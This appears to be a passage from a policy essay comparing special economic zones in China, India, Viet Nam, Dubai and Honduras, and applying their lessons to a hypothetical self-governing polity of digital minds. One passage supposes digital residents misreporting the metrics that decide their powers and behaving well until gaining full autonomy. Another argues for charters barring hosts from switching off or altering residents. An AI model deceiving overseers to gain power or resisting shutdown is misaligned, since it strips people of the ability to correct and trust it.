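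The sample leaves out Shenzhen and the other three original zones because they opened before the data began. Shenzhen's growth far exceeded the typical zone's. At 27 percent a year, it grew by 20 percent in about nine months, though it would certainly have grown a good deal without a zone.

Lu and colleagues studied 663 lower-level zones, run by provincial governments and dated to 2006. Using censuses from 2004 and 2008 that covered more than three million manufacturing firms, they compared 3,963 villages inside zones with 55,986 other villages in the same counties. After two years, the zone villages had 58 percent more capital, 49 percent more output and 35 percent more jobs than they would otherwise have had. Most of this came from new firms arriving rather than existing ones growing. They also compared areas within a kilometre on either side of a zone's boundary, where the land and roads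 are much the same.

These zones attracted a great deal of capital, but wages rose by only 2.9 percent. Even so, Lu and colleagues estimate the benefits over three years at $22.6 billion in profits, wages and rents, against $7 billion in lost tax.

Alder and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear effect of provincial zones on a city's output. Both results could be right, because a few villages can gain many factories without noticeably changing the total output of a city of several million. Some of the factories might also have opened elsewhere in the same city even without the zones, although Lu and colleagues found little sign that zones drew business away from the areas around them.

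The start dates of these provincial zones are also in some doubt. By 2003 China had 6,866 development zones, many of which local governments had set up on their own. Beijing investigated them for breaches of land-use plans, and by the end of 2006 it had approved 1,568 and abolished the rest. Lu and colleagues also list exactly 1,568 zones, apart from the original four. Some of those dated 2006 may therefore be older zones that survived the investigation. In that case, the study partly compares places that had already passed the investigation with places that were never investigated.

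### Weak zones and strong ones

Few zones elsewhere have done nearly as well as Shenzhen. Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong (2019), in *Toward economically dynamic special economic zones in emerging countries*, used satellite images of night-time light to track 346 zones in 22 countries from 2007 to 2012. Brighter zones tend to have more firms and workers, and the images cover countries that publish no reliable figures on their zones. The average zone grew at about the same rate as its country. Only 65 zones grew clearly faster than their countries, and one in four grew much more slowly.

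Comparing zones with national growth rather than with similar places may be a little unfair to them. Governments often put zones in poor regions, where keeping up with the national average may be an achievement. Measuring growth by light also misses some progress, such as when a factory switches from making shirts to making electronics without adding lamps. But even with generous allowances for both problems, these results are hard to reconcile with governments' hopes for zones.

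Location seems to matter more than privileges. Frick and colleagues found that zones grew faster if they were large, close to a big city and in a country that already had industry, but found no consistent link between growth and tax breaks. According to fDi Intelligence, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development studied zones in the countries where it works and found that only nearness to a port significantly predicted success. Ports would matter little to digital minds, but fast data connections might matter to them.

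India passed a zone law in 2005, but by 2014 firms were operating on only 62 percent of the land set aside, according to *Report No. 21 of 2014* by the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), the state auditor. Some developers acquired large tracts in the name of a zone, used only part of the land, and later had some of it released to profit from rising prices. The zones produced less than 8 percent of the expected jobs, according to the audit summary in *Land-Acquisition Warnings From India's Special Zones*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Firms in the zones received tax breaks of about 831 billion rupees, as Mitra-Jha reported in *SEZs have failed to deliver, shows CAG report* (2014), but the auditor found no significant effect on national growth, trade or employment.

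A real local gain could easily be too small to show up in national figures for an economy the size of India's. *Place-based Policies, Structural Change and Female Labor* (Gallé, Overbeck and colleagues, 2022) matched a census of Indian firms to the locations of zones set up between 2005 and 2013. Near the zones, jobs in manufacturing and services increased while farm work declined, especially for women. The zones did change the places around them, but by much less than the government had promised.

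One explanation for the difference between the two countries is that the people in charge had different incentives. A Chinese official got promoted if the zone grew, while an Indian developer could make money from the land even if no factory opened. *Do Special Economic Zones Boost Employment?* (Limosani, Millemaci and colleagues, 2025) summarises a related argument about India by the political scientist Meir Alkon, that zones help an area develop only if local politicians and officials benefit from its development and have few chances to enrich themselves in other ways.

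Recent studies of other countries report better results for people who live near zones. *How Special Economic Zones promote household wealth in Africa* (Abagna, Hornok and Mulyukova, 2025) found that households within 10 kilometres of a zone gained better housing, electricity and sanitation. Families who already lived there gained about as much as newcomers, but households farther away had no measurable gains. In Viet Nam, Tafese, Lay and Tran (2025) found that zones moved people quickly from family farming into foreign-owned factories and raised wages.

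But Nilsson Hakkala (2026), in *The Role of Special Economic Zones in Shaping Viet Nam's Local Business*, found harms that would not show up in headline figures. In Vietnamese provinces where zones covered more land, foreign firms multiplied, while domestic private firms became fewer and earned less. Local government also became less transparent, and firms paid more "informal charges", meaning bribes. Reformers hope that good rules will spread outwards from the zone, but these results show almost the opposite.

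Limosani and colleagues combined 851 estimates of zones' effect on employment from 33 studies. The plain average is a gain of 24 percent. But the least precise studies tend to report the largest gains, as one would expect if researchers and journals favor positive results. Correcting for this pattern lowers the average to about 1 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Limosani and colleagues' more detailed model, which also allows for differences between countries and methods, estimates a gain of 10 percent in developing countries for studies that follow best practice. But they count publication in a journal as part of best practice, and publication alone adds almost six of the ten points. If journals favour positive results, the true effect is probably smaller.

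### Starting small and keeping a way back

Other hosts cannot copy Shenzhen's position beside Hong Kong, but they could copy the way Beijing ran the programme. Beijing started with four small areas, where failure would have done the country little harm, and added more as results came in. Between 2003 and 2006 it took zone status away from more than three-quarters of all zones. From 2010 it gave national status to some provincial zones that met standards for growth, workplace safety and environmental protection.

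This approach made reform easier to agree on. Rules outside the zones barely changed at first, so few people lost anything. Conservatives could also accept the zones more readily because they might still be able to close them. By 1984 the four zones were attracting 26 percent of China's foreign investment, according to Alder and colleagues, and this success softened conservative opposition.

The statistical studies compare places that had zones with places that didn't. Nearly all the Chinese zones belonged to the same gradual programme, so the studies don't test whether gradual reform works better than sudden reform. The argument for gradual reform therefore rests on historical evidence, which is persuasive but comes from only one country.

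The economist Lant Pritchett, who also replied to Lutter, doubts that many states could repeat what China did. Its government had the control and administrative skill to run deliberate experiments, and it could learn from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Pritchett suspects that many weaker states couldn't make a zone credible, while some capable ones, such as Indonesia under Suharto, grew quickly without relying on this approach.

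Investors came despite the commitment problem that led Romer to ask for a guarantor. A likely reason is that Beijing wanted to open more zones. If it had seized factories in Shenzhen, it would have frightened off the investors it needed in the next 14 cities.

### Staged autonomy for a digital population

A government nervous about hosting a digital-mind polity could also start by granting it a few powers and add others later. One possible sequence follows.

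| Power the residents gain | What the host measures before going further | What reversal would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Settling contract disputes among themselves | Whether losers comply, and whether outsiders get what the residents owe them | The host's courts take the cases back |
| Holding property and setting taxes | Unpaid debts, local electricity prices, residents' earnings above running costs | The host freezes or takes over the city's funds |
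| Deciding who may join and who may make copies | Population against an agreed limit, computing time per resident | The host pauses or deletes some residents, or rations their computing time |
| Writing and enforcing criminal law, with outside inspection | What inspectors find, and how the city deals with it | The host polices every machine on which residents run |

Total output, the usual measure of a zone's success, would be a poor measure of a digital city's. Shenzhen grew by 54 percent a year between 1980 and 1984, and a digital city could match that just by copying its workers, without making any of them better off. A better measure would be how much a typical resident has left after paying for electricity and computing, which is the digital equivalent of Wang's comparison of wages with living costs. The host should also monitor the surrounding area, since the Vietnamese zones attracted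 foreign firms while domestic firms shrank.

The residents would know which measurements decided whether they got more power, so they might misreport them. Alder and colleagues used satellite images and electricity records because officials might have inflated their figures. A host could likewise use electricity meters and the accounts of outside trading partners, which would be harder for residents to falsify than their own reports. But a record of good conduct doesn't show what someone will do with more power. A population with bad intentions could behave perfectly until it reached the last stage, so the host would want to keep its inspectors even then.

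A digital experiment could be much better than a human one in one respect: the host could run two copies of the same population and give a new power to only one. The two groups would start out identical, which would remove the problem of chosen sites, and if they could not trade with each other, activity could not simply move between them. But the minds in the group without the power would have exactly the same claim to self-government as the others. When a medical trial succeeds, doctors often offer the treatment to the patients who went without it. The host could likewise extend the power to the second group, but it would then have to support two cities.

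The length of each stage would also be hard to set. China waited four years between its first zones and the next 14, and the effects that Alder and colleagues measured took about ten years to build up. If digital minds thought ten times as fast as humans, a four-year stage would feel to them like forty years. A five-month stage would feel like about four years, but in five months the host might see little of the effect on its power grid or on neighbouring firms, because these would still change at human speed.

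The analogy with Shenzhen is weakest when the host shuts a zone down. When Beijing abolished thousands of zones, firms could lose a tax break or a cheap lease, but the people who worked there were still Chinese citizens living in China. Digital residents might depend on the city for the machines they run on, and those created there would have no earlier home to return to. The host's ability to close the city, meant as a safeguard against a failed experiment, could therefore easily become a power to end its residents' lives.

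A charter could let the host withdraw any power of self-government but forbid it to switch off, alter or copy existing residents without their consent. If the host withdrew those powers, its courts would take over disputes and the residents would continue under its ordinary law. But that law would have to recognise them, or withdrawing the charter would leave them with no protection.

Somebody would also have to pay for the machines while residents looked for another home. If each resident, like the hypothetical mind, earned $1.00 an hour and spent 95 cents on running costs, a year's notice would cost about $8,300 per resident. A resident saving the remaining 5 cents an hour would need nineteen years to put that much aside. The host would probably have to set up a fund and pay into it before the first resident arrived, preferably in a bank abroad.

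The host would find the arrangement harder to reverse as the city grew. If local hospitals and firms relied on the residents' work, closing the city would hurt voters, which might protect the residents better than anything in the charter. But a host that foresaw this might stop after the second stage, leaving residents with an economy but no government of their own. Shenzhen has gone little further than that, since Beijing has widened the city's economic freedom many times in more than forty years but still chooses its leaders.

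## The institutional record: Dubai's common-law financial zones

The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a district that Dubai set up in 2004, has its own civil and commercial law, financial regulator and English-language courts. Beijing gave Shenzhen unusual economic rules, but firms there still took their disputes to Chinese courts. The DIFC has lasted for more than twenty years, so its statutes and court records are good evidence of how one state can run two legal systems side by side.

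### How the district got its own law

Dubai is one of seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The federal constitution reserves banking, company law and the main civil and commercial legislation for the federation, so Dubai couldn't exempt a district from those laws by itself. In January 2004 the UAE government's *Constitutional Amendment No (1) of 2003* (2004) gave the federation power to create financial free zones and to decide which federal rules would not apply there.

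Two months later, the UAE government's *Federal Law No.8 of 2004 Regarding The Financial Free Zones* exempted such zones from federal civil and commercial law. All other federal laws still apply there, including the penal code and the law on money laundering. The statute also shielded domestic banks and insurers from competition by barring firms in a zone from taking deposits from the UAE market, dealing in dirhams (the UAE currency), or selling any insurance in the country except reinsurance. Federal officials may inspect a zone and report their findings to the cabinet. A federal decree then created the DIFC, and the cabinet set its boundary to enclose about 110 acres in the middle of Dubai, according to the DIFC Courts' *Legal framework*.

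The exemption left the district with no commercial law, so Dubai had to supply one. The Government of Dubai's *Law No. (9) of 2004* (2004) set up an authority to run the district and a regulator, the Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA), to license and supervise financial firms. These bodies draft laws in their own fields, but only the ruler can enact them. The 2004 law also promised firms a zero tax rate for fifty years, full foreign ownership and freedom from nationalisation. It left crimes committed in the district to Dubai's ordinary courts, which work in Arabic. If a banker there steals from a client, the client can sue in the district in English, but prosecutors bring charges in the ordinary courts.

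Dubai imported judges as well as law. The DIFC courts' first chief justice, Anthony Evans, was a retired English appeal judge, and his successor, Michael Hwang, came from Singapore. Under the current statute, the Government of Dubai's *Law No. (2) of 2025 Concerning Dubai International Financial Centre Courts* (2025), the ruler appoints every judge and can remove one only for incapacity or misconduct, after an inquiry by a committee he also appoints. This protects judges well against litigants and ordinary officials but less well against the ruler. Overseas judges also serve limited terms, and one who hoped for renewal might be reluctant to annoy him.

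Abu Dhabi, the capital, opened a rival zone called Abu Dhabi Global Market in 2015. The DIFC writes its own statutes on broadly English lines, whereas Abu Dhabi Global Market applies English common law directly, as it stands at any given time. A lender there can rely on English precedents without checking whether a local statute departs from them, and the law stays current as English judges decide new cases. But Abu Dhabi gives up some control, because a ruling in London can change the zone's law without local consent.

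### A dispute from filing to payment

Suppose a software company in the DIFC installs a booking system for a hotel chain elsewhere in Dubai, and the chain refuses to pay the price of 4 million dirhams, about $1.1 million. The company can sue in the DIFC courts because it is a DIFC company. Two firms with no connection to the district can also use these courts if they expressly agree to in writing, an option Dubai introduced in 2011.

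The company has six years to bring its claim. A single judge hears it in English, almost certainly online, and applies DIFC law unless the contract names another law. If the company fears the chain will hide its money, the judge can freeze the chain's assets or order it to disclose them. The loser can ask permission to appeal to a panel of three judges, whose decision is final.

If the company wins, it still has to collect from a chain whose hotels and bank accounts are outside the district, where the DIFC courts can't seize anything themselves. The company therefore obtains an official Arabic translation of the judgment and a formal endorsement that makes it enforceable. The DIFC courts write to the Dubai courts asking for help, and the company pays a fee. A Dubai judge then seizes the money under local procedure and passes it back. The judge may report a legal obstacle to enforcement but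 may not reconsider who was right.

That last restriction is probably the most valuable provision in the statute. Without it, the hotel chain could lose a trial in English and then reargue the whole case in Arabic, so few firms would pay for the first trial.

Creditors with no connection to the district use the same route. *New DIFC Court Law* (2026), the law firm Akin's review of the statute's first year, describes a creditor who had won a case in England against a debtor with assets in Dubai but none in the DIFC. The DIFC court issued an enforcement order and a receivership order anyway, so that the creditor could pursue the assets elsewhere in the city. Abu Dhabi's legislation bars its zone courts from acting as a conduit in this way.

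### Conflicts between the two court systems

Dubai's ordinary courts and the DIFC courts have often claimed the same case. King & Spalding's *Enhancing Jurisdictional Clarity* (2024) blames both for interpreting their own powers broadly, which led to parallel trials of one dispute. A joint committee settled such conflicts from 2016, and in April 2024 the ruler replaced it with a stronger tribunal. It has three judges from each system and a secretary general, according to HSF Kramer's *Dubai's new judicial authority* (2024). The president of Dubai's highest court chairs it, and the DIFC's deputy chief justice is deputy chairman. Its decisions can't be appealed, and the principles it lays down bind both court systems in later cases, which is unusual in a country whose ordinary courts don't treat precedents as binding.

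Under the old committee, a referral automatically halted the proceedings, so a debtor could delay a case by inventing a conflict. HSF Kramer expected the automatic halt to continue, but Akin's later review reports that the tribunal now decides for itself whether to pause a case, which makes this tactic less attractive.

One of the tribunal's early decisions went against the DIFC courts. The winner of an arbitration held in Dubai, outside the district, asked the DIFC courts to enforce the award and freeze the loser's assets, while the loser asked the Dubai courts to annul it. The tribunal stopped the DIFC case because the dispute had no link to the district and Dubai's own courts supervise arbitrations held there. Akin objects that the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing arbitral awards, allows enforcement while a request for annulment is pending. The tribunal's reasons were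 respectable and one case doesn't establish a pattern, but Dubai, as the host, does hold the tribunal's chair.

The 2025 statute dealt more with disputes abroad. It set up a mediation centre and wrote into law an earlier ruling that the DIFC courts can issue temporary orders in support of foreign proceedings, as CMS's *DIFC Law No. (2) of 2025* explains. The district's appeal court has since held that judges may freeze assets anywhere in the world to support a foreign lawsuit, provided the DIFC courts could enforce the eventual judgment. A judge in a later case added that this didn't make the court a "universal policeman". The district's courts now have wider powers overseas, even though the tribunal can restrain them more firmly within Dubai.

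### Firms, cases and claims

The district had 10,000 active companies in October 2026, its chief executive, Arif Amiri, told the newspaper Al Bayan (*دبي تبني أول ولاية قضائية تجمع البشر ووكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي والروبوتات*, 2026). They included 327 banks and capital-markets firms, nearly 600 wealth and asset managers, and more than 1,900 firms in AI, financial technology and related fields.

The DIFC Courts (2026) reported receiving 810 cases in the first half of 2026, a quarter more than in the same period of 2025, with claims worth 10.02 billion dirhams ($2.73 billion). In all of 2025 they received 1,509 cases worth 18.6 billion dirhams, as the DIFC Courts (2026) reported in February.

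The value of claims is a poor guide to how much people trust the courts, because a few very large disputes make it swing sharply. It was 15 billion dirhams in the first half of 2023 (DIFC Courts, *Press releases*) and 1.05 billion in the first half of 2024 (DIFC Courts, 2024). Twenty-three arbitration claims accounted for 4.5 billion dirhams, about two-thirds of the total, in the first half of 2025 (DIFC Courts, 2025).

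The number of cases has been steadier, but most are small. In the first half of 2026, the small claims tribunal handled 479 of the 810 cases, with an average value of 94,000 dirhams.

Opt-in cases are more informative because nobody had to bring them to these courts. There were 243 in the first half of 2026, and the courts' director called the results "the figures of a jurisdiction chosen, not assigned". However, 201 of the 243 were small claims, according to the Dubai Media Office's *DIFC Courts attract parties from UAE, 22 jurisdictions in H1 2026* (2026). The courts are evidently useful to ordinary businesses, but the figures are weaker evidence that multinational firms prefer them. Some of the choices may also be one-sided, since a company can put an opt-in clause in its standard contract and require customers to accept it or go elsewhere.

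None of these numbers isolates the effect of the law, because firms in the DIFC got English-style courts, zero tax, full foreign ownership and an office near hundreds of other banks at the same time. A rise in cases might reflect greater confidence in the courts or simply more disputes. A better test would compare the DIFC with another Dubai free zone that offers similar tax breaks but uses the ordinary courts, though banks and warehouses would still choose different zones for reasons unrelated to the courts. A lack of public complaints doesn't prove much either, because the 2025 statute lets the courts fine anyone who publicly defames them.

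### Why the arrangement has lasted

The ruler could have abolished the DIFC's legal system at almost any time, but he expanded it. The simplest explanation is that he gains more by keeping it. If he seized the district, the tenants would leave and take their contracts and clients with them. He therefore has much less reason to seize it than a government hosting a mine or a factory would, and the district has lasted without a foreign guarantor.

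His interest doesn't protect every promise equally. Dubai made the fifty-year promise, but in 2023 the federation introduced a corporate tax, and companies in free zones now keep the zero rate only on qualifying income. An investor who relies on a promise from one level of government can still lose out when another level changes the law.

The narrow scope of the DIFC's powers also helped. Shopkeepers elsewhere in Dubai kept the same law, and the ban on taking local deposits gave domestic banks little reason to complain. The police, the criminal courts and immigration control stayed under the existing authorities, so the host lost no power it needed for its own security.

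The third explanation is the absence of elections. No opposition party could win power in Dubai by promising to abolish the DIFC, the way Madagascar's new rulers had won support by attacking a land lease to foreigners. The federation and Dubai passed the constitutional amendment and the main statutes within a single year. Honduras also planned common-law courts for its ZEDEs, but those zones had to survive changes of elected government.

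These explanations are hard to separate because they nearly always occur together. Abu Dhabi also has a hereditary ruler and a narrow financial zone, and Qatar and Kazakhstan, which set up similar courts, are also authoritarian. The ruler's interest probably matters most. An elected president might have the same interest in keeping a profitable zone, but a successor might not. Dubai's ruler benefits from the bargain and expects to stay in office for life, then pass the office on to his family.

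This is only moderately encouraging for a digital-mind polity. A host might well tolerate a polity that had narrow powers and made money. But the polity would lack the DIFC's best protection, because a host that seized a data centre could keep the residents.

### What imported law would do for digital residents

Imported law works in Dubai mainly because people already know it. A London bank can predict how an English-style court will read a loan agreement, since English judges have interpreted thousands of similar ones. The bank also trusts judges who made their reputations elsewhere. A newly written code would have no such record, however good its rules were.

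Digital residents might not need this familiarity, because a mind that could read and analyse an entire legal code in a few minutes would have little reason to prefer an old one. Human trading partners would still have good reason to prefer one, and the polity would have to buy electricity and chips from them, so imported law would be most useful in dealings with outsiders. Among themselves, residents might do better with rules written for their own circumstances, because a precedent is useful only when the old case resembles the new one.

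Human judges could also be very slow for residents who think much faster. The polity could use digital judges for disputes between residents and bring in human judges from abroad when one side is an outsider.

Dubai's enforcement rules would transfer quite well. A host could agree to enforce the polity's judgments without reconsidering who was right, since otherwise no outsider would bother to sue there. The host could ask for a reasoned judgment that a human official can read and check, in place of the Arabic translation that Dubai requires. It would also need a tribunal for conflicts between the two court systems, with equal numbers of members from each. The residents would probably want a chair from a third country, because a host judge with the casting vote could gradually take back powers that the charter granted.

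Some judgments might be enforceable without the host's help. Essaid (2026), in *How Dubai's DIFC Courts want to bring justice to the blockchain*, reports that the DIFC courts have proposed a global framework for enforcing rulings directly against digital assets. A polity's court could likewise collect a debt by transferring the debtor's digital assets. But in a city where residents pay for the computing they run on, emptying an account could also end the resident's life. The law would have to protect a minimum amount of computing time from creditors, as many countries protect a debtor's clothes and tools.

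### AI agents under the zone's present rules

The DIFC already regulates AI, but as something that people use. Regulation 10, which it introduced in late 2023, governs how autonomous and semi-autonomous systems process personal data (Mayer Brown, *AI Regulation in the DIFC*, 2026). AGORA summarizes the regulation as requiring such systems to process data for purposes that humans have defined (*DIFC Data Protection Regulations, Regulation 10*). In June 2026 the DIFC proposed amendments that would clarify when systems need certification and define the job of an "Autonomous Systems Officer" (Dayanand, *DIFC gives firms 30 days to respond to new AI data rules*, 2026).

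In April 2026 the district announced that it would become "AI-Native", with governance frameworks that cover AI agents and robots as well as people, according to the Dubai Media Office's *DIFC to become the world's first AI Native financial centre*. Amiri told Al Bayan that the DIFC was building the first jurisdiction where people, AI agents and robots work side by side. The announced plans don't include legal personality for the agents, so they fall short of a home for digital minds. *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a research paper from the DFSA, the district's regulator, likewise describes agents as acting under delegated authority.

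A digital polity could not adopt Regulation 10 unchanged. Its residents would set many of their own purposes, and handling personal data for any of those purposes would break the rule on human-defined purposes.

### Which branches of law would fit

Some branches of English law would need only small changes for digital minds, while others depend almost entirely on the assumptions that each person has one body and one lifespan and that the number of people is fixed.

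| Branch | Assumes one body | Assumes one lifespan | Assumes one countable person | What a digital polity could import |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | No | No | No, since companies can merge and split | Most of it |
| Contract | No | Rarely | Yes, to decide who owes what | Most of it, with a rule for copies |
| Property | No | Yes, for inheritance | Yes, to decide who owns what | Ownership and transfer, but not inheritance |
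| Tort (civil wrongs) | Yes, for injury | Yes, for damages | Yes | Rules on damage to property and finances |
| Family | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Criminal | Yes, for violence and prison | Yes, for sentences | Yes, to decide who is guilty | Offences such as fraud, but few punishments |

Company law fits best because a company is already a legal person with no body and no natural lifespan. When one company splits into two, legal rules determine which successor takes which assets and debts, and creditors can often object. A polity could similarly require a mind to file a plan for dividing its property before it copies itself. Companies also usually count votes by share rather than by person, so under that rule a new copy would bring no extra votes. That would remove the reward for copying, but only by giving power to the rich. The main gap is that company law relies on human directors,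 whom a court can fine, disqualify or imprison.

Enforcing a contract requires identifying who made the promise, but it hardly matters whether that party has a body. Suppose a mind borrows $1,000 and then copies itself. When several people jointly promise to repay the same debt, English law already lets the lender claim the full amount from any of them, though the lender can collect it only once. Extending this rule to copies would stop a borrower from escaping a debt by copying itself.

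Property law would let residents own money, shares and the chips they run on. If imported unchanged, it could also make the residents property themselves, because it treats software and stored data as things that people own or control. The charter would have to expressly exclude this. The DIFC courts have registered more than 14,300 wills, mostly for foreigners who want to choose their heirs. Inheritance law would be nearly useless to digital minds, however, because a will takes effect only when its maker dies, and a mind with good backups might never die.

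Tort law works when someone damages a resident's hardware or causes them financial loss, but its rules on injury give strange results. Suppose a careless technician deletes a resident whose last backup is a week old. An English court would assess a human victim's losses partly from lost earnings and life expectancy. The restored resident has the same life expectancy as before and has lost only a week's earnings, which at $1.00 an hour come to $168. No data centre would spend much on safety to avoid that bill, so the polity would need a separate penalty for deletion.

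Family law has the least to offer, because marriage, parentage and custody all depend on how humans live and reproduce. A parent's duty to support a child might still be worth borrowing. A mind that created another could owe it computing time until the new mind could earn its own.

The criminal law of fraud and blackmail would carry over fairly easily, since a digital mind can deceive or threaten as well as a human can, but the rules on homicide and imprisonment would need rewriting. If a court paused a convicted mind for ten years, the mind would experience none of that time and might suffer little beyond finding that the world had changed. Under most existing codes, deleting a resident would probably count as damage to a computer. Dubai's model doesn't help with rewriting these rules, because it leaves criminal law to the host state.

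## A political case history: Honduras and Próspera

Honduras, where elections regularly change the government, tried to create zones with much wider powers than Dubai's. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down its first charter-city law before anyone had built a city. A second law, in 2013, created a type of zone called the ZEDE, which a company used to found Próspera on the Caribbean island of Roatán. Congress repealed that law in 2022, and in 2024 the Supreme Court declared the whole ZEDE system void. Próspera has kept operating, and in July 2026 it signed an agreement with a new, friendlier government.

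Most people who have written about these events in detail have taken a side. The investors' fullest account is a legal pleading, Honduras Próspera's *Memorial de las Demandantes* (2025). On the other side, *Honduras* (2026), an article in the left-wing Spanish outlet Tercera Información, describes the zones as private fiefdoms. The two accounts disagree far more about whether the events were legitimate than about what happened.

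### The first charter-city law

The Honduran army overthrew President Manuel Zelaya in June 2009. The next elected president, Porfirio Lobo, took over a poor country that the coup had isolated, and Romer's proposal appealed to his advisers. In early 2011 Congress amended the constitution to allow "special development regions" (REDs, from the Spanish initials) with their own laws and courts. Mauritius offered to let its courts hear appeals from the REDs, which was about the closest Romer came to finding a guarantor.

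Romer was to chair a transparency committee of five outsiders who would oversee the regions. All five resigned in September 2012. They had learned from news reports that a government agency had signed a deal with a private developer, and officials would not show them the text. The government said the committee did not legally exist because the decree appointing its members had never appeared in the official gazette. The host state could therefore disable the check Romer had wanted on its power by leaving the decree unpublished.

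Opponents had already gone to court. They filed more than 50 constitutional challenges, Tercera Información reports, and an association of jurists accused Lobo of treason, along with the president of Congress and 126 legislators in the 128-seat chamber. The charge is less unusual in Honduras than it sounds in English, because the constitution applies the word "treason" to anyone who usurps the powers of the state.

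In October 2012 four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber found the RED amendment unconstitutional, and the full court upheld their ruling. An amendment can be unconstitutional in Honduras because the constitution has a few articles that Congress can't change by any majority. These articles, which lawyers there call *pétreos* ("set in stone"), protect things like the national territory and the form of government. The judges held that the regions violated both the form of government and national sovereignty.

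### New judges and a second law

In December 2012 Congress dismissed the four judges. Its leaders cited their ruling against a law for purging the police. Opponents of the charter cities saw the dismissals as punishment for the October ruling, and Tercera Información calls them a coup by technical means. Both motives may have played a part. Congress passed a new amendment creating the ZEDEs in January 2013, after removing the judges most likely to strike it down. A detailed law followed about eight months later.

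Tercera Información regards the ZEDE as essentially the RED under a new name. Honduras Próspera replies that the new framework preserved Honduran sovereignty while giving the zones a high degree of autonomy and fifty years of legal stability. The drafters did make concessions, such as keeping Honduran criminal law in force. But a ZEDE could still have its own taxes, courts, labour rules and security force, which were most of what people had objected to in the RED.

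The Supreme Court approved the new framework in 2014, after Congress had replaced four of its judges. In 2024, a different set of judges ruled the framework unconstitutional.

| Ruling | What the Supreme Court decided | Complaint about the judges |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | The RED amendment is unconstitutional | Congress dismissed four of them two months later |
| 2014 | The ZEDE framework is constitutional | Opponents say Congress had removed the judges who would have objected |
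| 2024 | The ZEDE framework was void from the start | Investors say the government had packed the court |

Each side can therefore cite the country's highest court and dismiss the other side's ruling as the work of captured judges. The charge of court-packing seems stronger against the 2014 court, whose membership had changed because Congress dismissed judges mid-term. The judges who ruled in 2024 took office when the previous court's term ended, and Congress had divided the fifteen seats among three parties, none of which got a majority.

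The 2013 law also created a Committee for the Adoption of Best Practices to approve each zone's rules and its chief official. The president chose the members, and the first group included several foreign free-market advocates. People living in a proposed zone would normally vote on joining, but the law waived this vote for thinly populated stretches of coast. Romer had recommended empty sites so that nobody would lose anything, but under this law the few residents of a site classed as thinly populated got no vote.

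### How Próspera came to Roatán

The first zone took years to open. Erick Brimen, a Venezuelan-American financier, and Gabriel Delgado founded the company behind it, Honduras Próspera, with backing from Silicon Valley investors. They drew up a plan for Roatán in 2017, and the government certified the zone that December. The committee approved its charter in 2018. The company decided early to expand to Satuyé, a port site in the mainland city of La Ceiba.

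In 2021, with an election due in November, the government strengthened the zones' position several times. In March it signed a stability agreement with Honduras Próspera. In May Congress widened the zones' tax exemptions, and in June the Supreme Court set up a special jurisdiction for them, modelled on common law. The government and the company amended the stability agreement on 18 November, ten days before the vote. An investor who expects a hostile government has good reason to want more written guarantees, but a new government can easily attack guarantees that its predecessor signed so close to the election.

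Two other ZEDEs opened around the same time. Ciudad Morazán offered housing and factory space near the industrial city of San Pedro Sula, and Orquídea grew vegetables for export in the south. Both were much less ambitious than Próspera and received much less publicity.

### How Próspera governs

Próspera's chief executive is its technical secretary, who must by law be Honduran. The lawyer Jorge Colindres holds the post. A nine-member council makes the rules. Five members are elected, and the company Honduras Próspera appoints the other four. Most decisions need a two-thirds majority of six votes, so the elected members can't pass them without at least one of the company's appointees. The four appointees can't pass these decisions alone either, but they can block them by voting together.

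A for-profit corporation, North Bay GSP, provides the zone's public services. The financial regulator, the Roatán Financial Services Authority, is a division of that corporation, according to Próspera's *Legal Stability Disclosure and Disclaimer* (2025). The regulator's director has given a witness statement for Honduras Próspera in its case against the state. In Dubai, by contrast, a public authority regulates the financial zone. A regulator inside a private company may do its job well but would be in an awkward position if it had to discipline the developer.

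Residents and firms take their civil disputes to the Próspera Arbitration Center, a Texas company whose members are the developer, Honduras Próspera, and some retired judges and legal experts from the United States. The center is also one of the three claimants suing Honduras. A resident with a grievance against the developer would therefore bring it to a body that the developer partly owns and that is its partner in a lawsuit. Individual arbitrators may well be fair-minded, but Romer objected to private cities because he knew of none with judges whom the executive didn't control, and Próspera hasn't clearly answered that objection.

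Prospective residents sign an "Agreement of Coexistence", a contract accepting the zone's rules. Supporters see this as better consent than ordinary citizens give, since people born in Honduras never sign an agreement to follow its laws. But the contract records only the consent of new residents, so it is not evidence that the zone's neighbours agreed.

The contract has also become riskier to sign. Próspera's 2025 notice requires everyone who uses its services to release the developer, the zone and their affiliates from any claim arising from changes in the zone's legal status. Users must also indemnify them against losses and lawyers' fees that result from the user's reliance on the zone. Próspera's *Legal Stability Disclosure and Disclaimer* (2024), an earlier version, warned of the same dangers and disclaimed responsibility for them, but did not require a release or indemnity.

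Firms in regulated industries can choose their regulations. A clinic might adopt the medical rules of an approved foreign country, propose its own rules, or operate under common-law liability with insurance to pay anyone it harms. According to the 2025 notice, Próspera's own trust has chosen a set of rules called "Próspera Fintech Regulation A", while two Próspera insurers operate under the zone's common-law code. This choice lets firms try things that other countries forbid or haven't yet approved, and clinics in the zone have sold experimental gene therapies. The weakness is that a firm can pick whichever rules cost it least. Common-law liability also relies on insurers to notice danger and charge for it, which works better if the insurer is independent of the zone's developer.

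Taxes in Próspera are low and simple. By its published rates, individuals pay an effective 5 percent of gross income and businesses pay 1 percent of revenue, with a 2.5 percent tax on retail sales. Under the ZEDE law, 12 percent of what a zone collects goes to the Honduran state. A programmer earning $40,000 would pay Próspera $2,000 in income tax, of which Honduras would get $240.

Taxing revenue rather than profit heavily favours firms with high profit margins. Suppose a software firm and a grocer each have $1 million in sales and pay $10,000 in tax. If the software firm makes a profit of $400,000, it loses 2.5 percent of it. If the grocer makes $20,000, it loses half. Digital minds would probably be more like the grocer, so a tax that is light for human programmers could be ruinous for digital ones. The hypothetical mind that earns $1.00 an hour and keeps 5 cents after running costs would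 lose a fifth of its surplus at the business rate and all of it at the individual rate.

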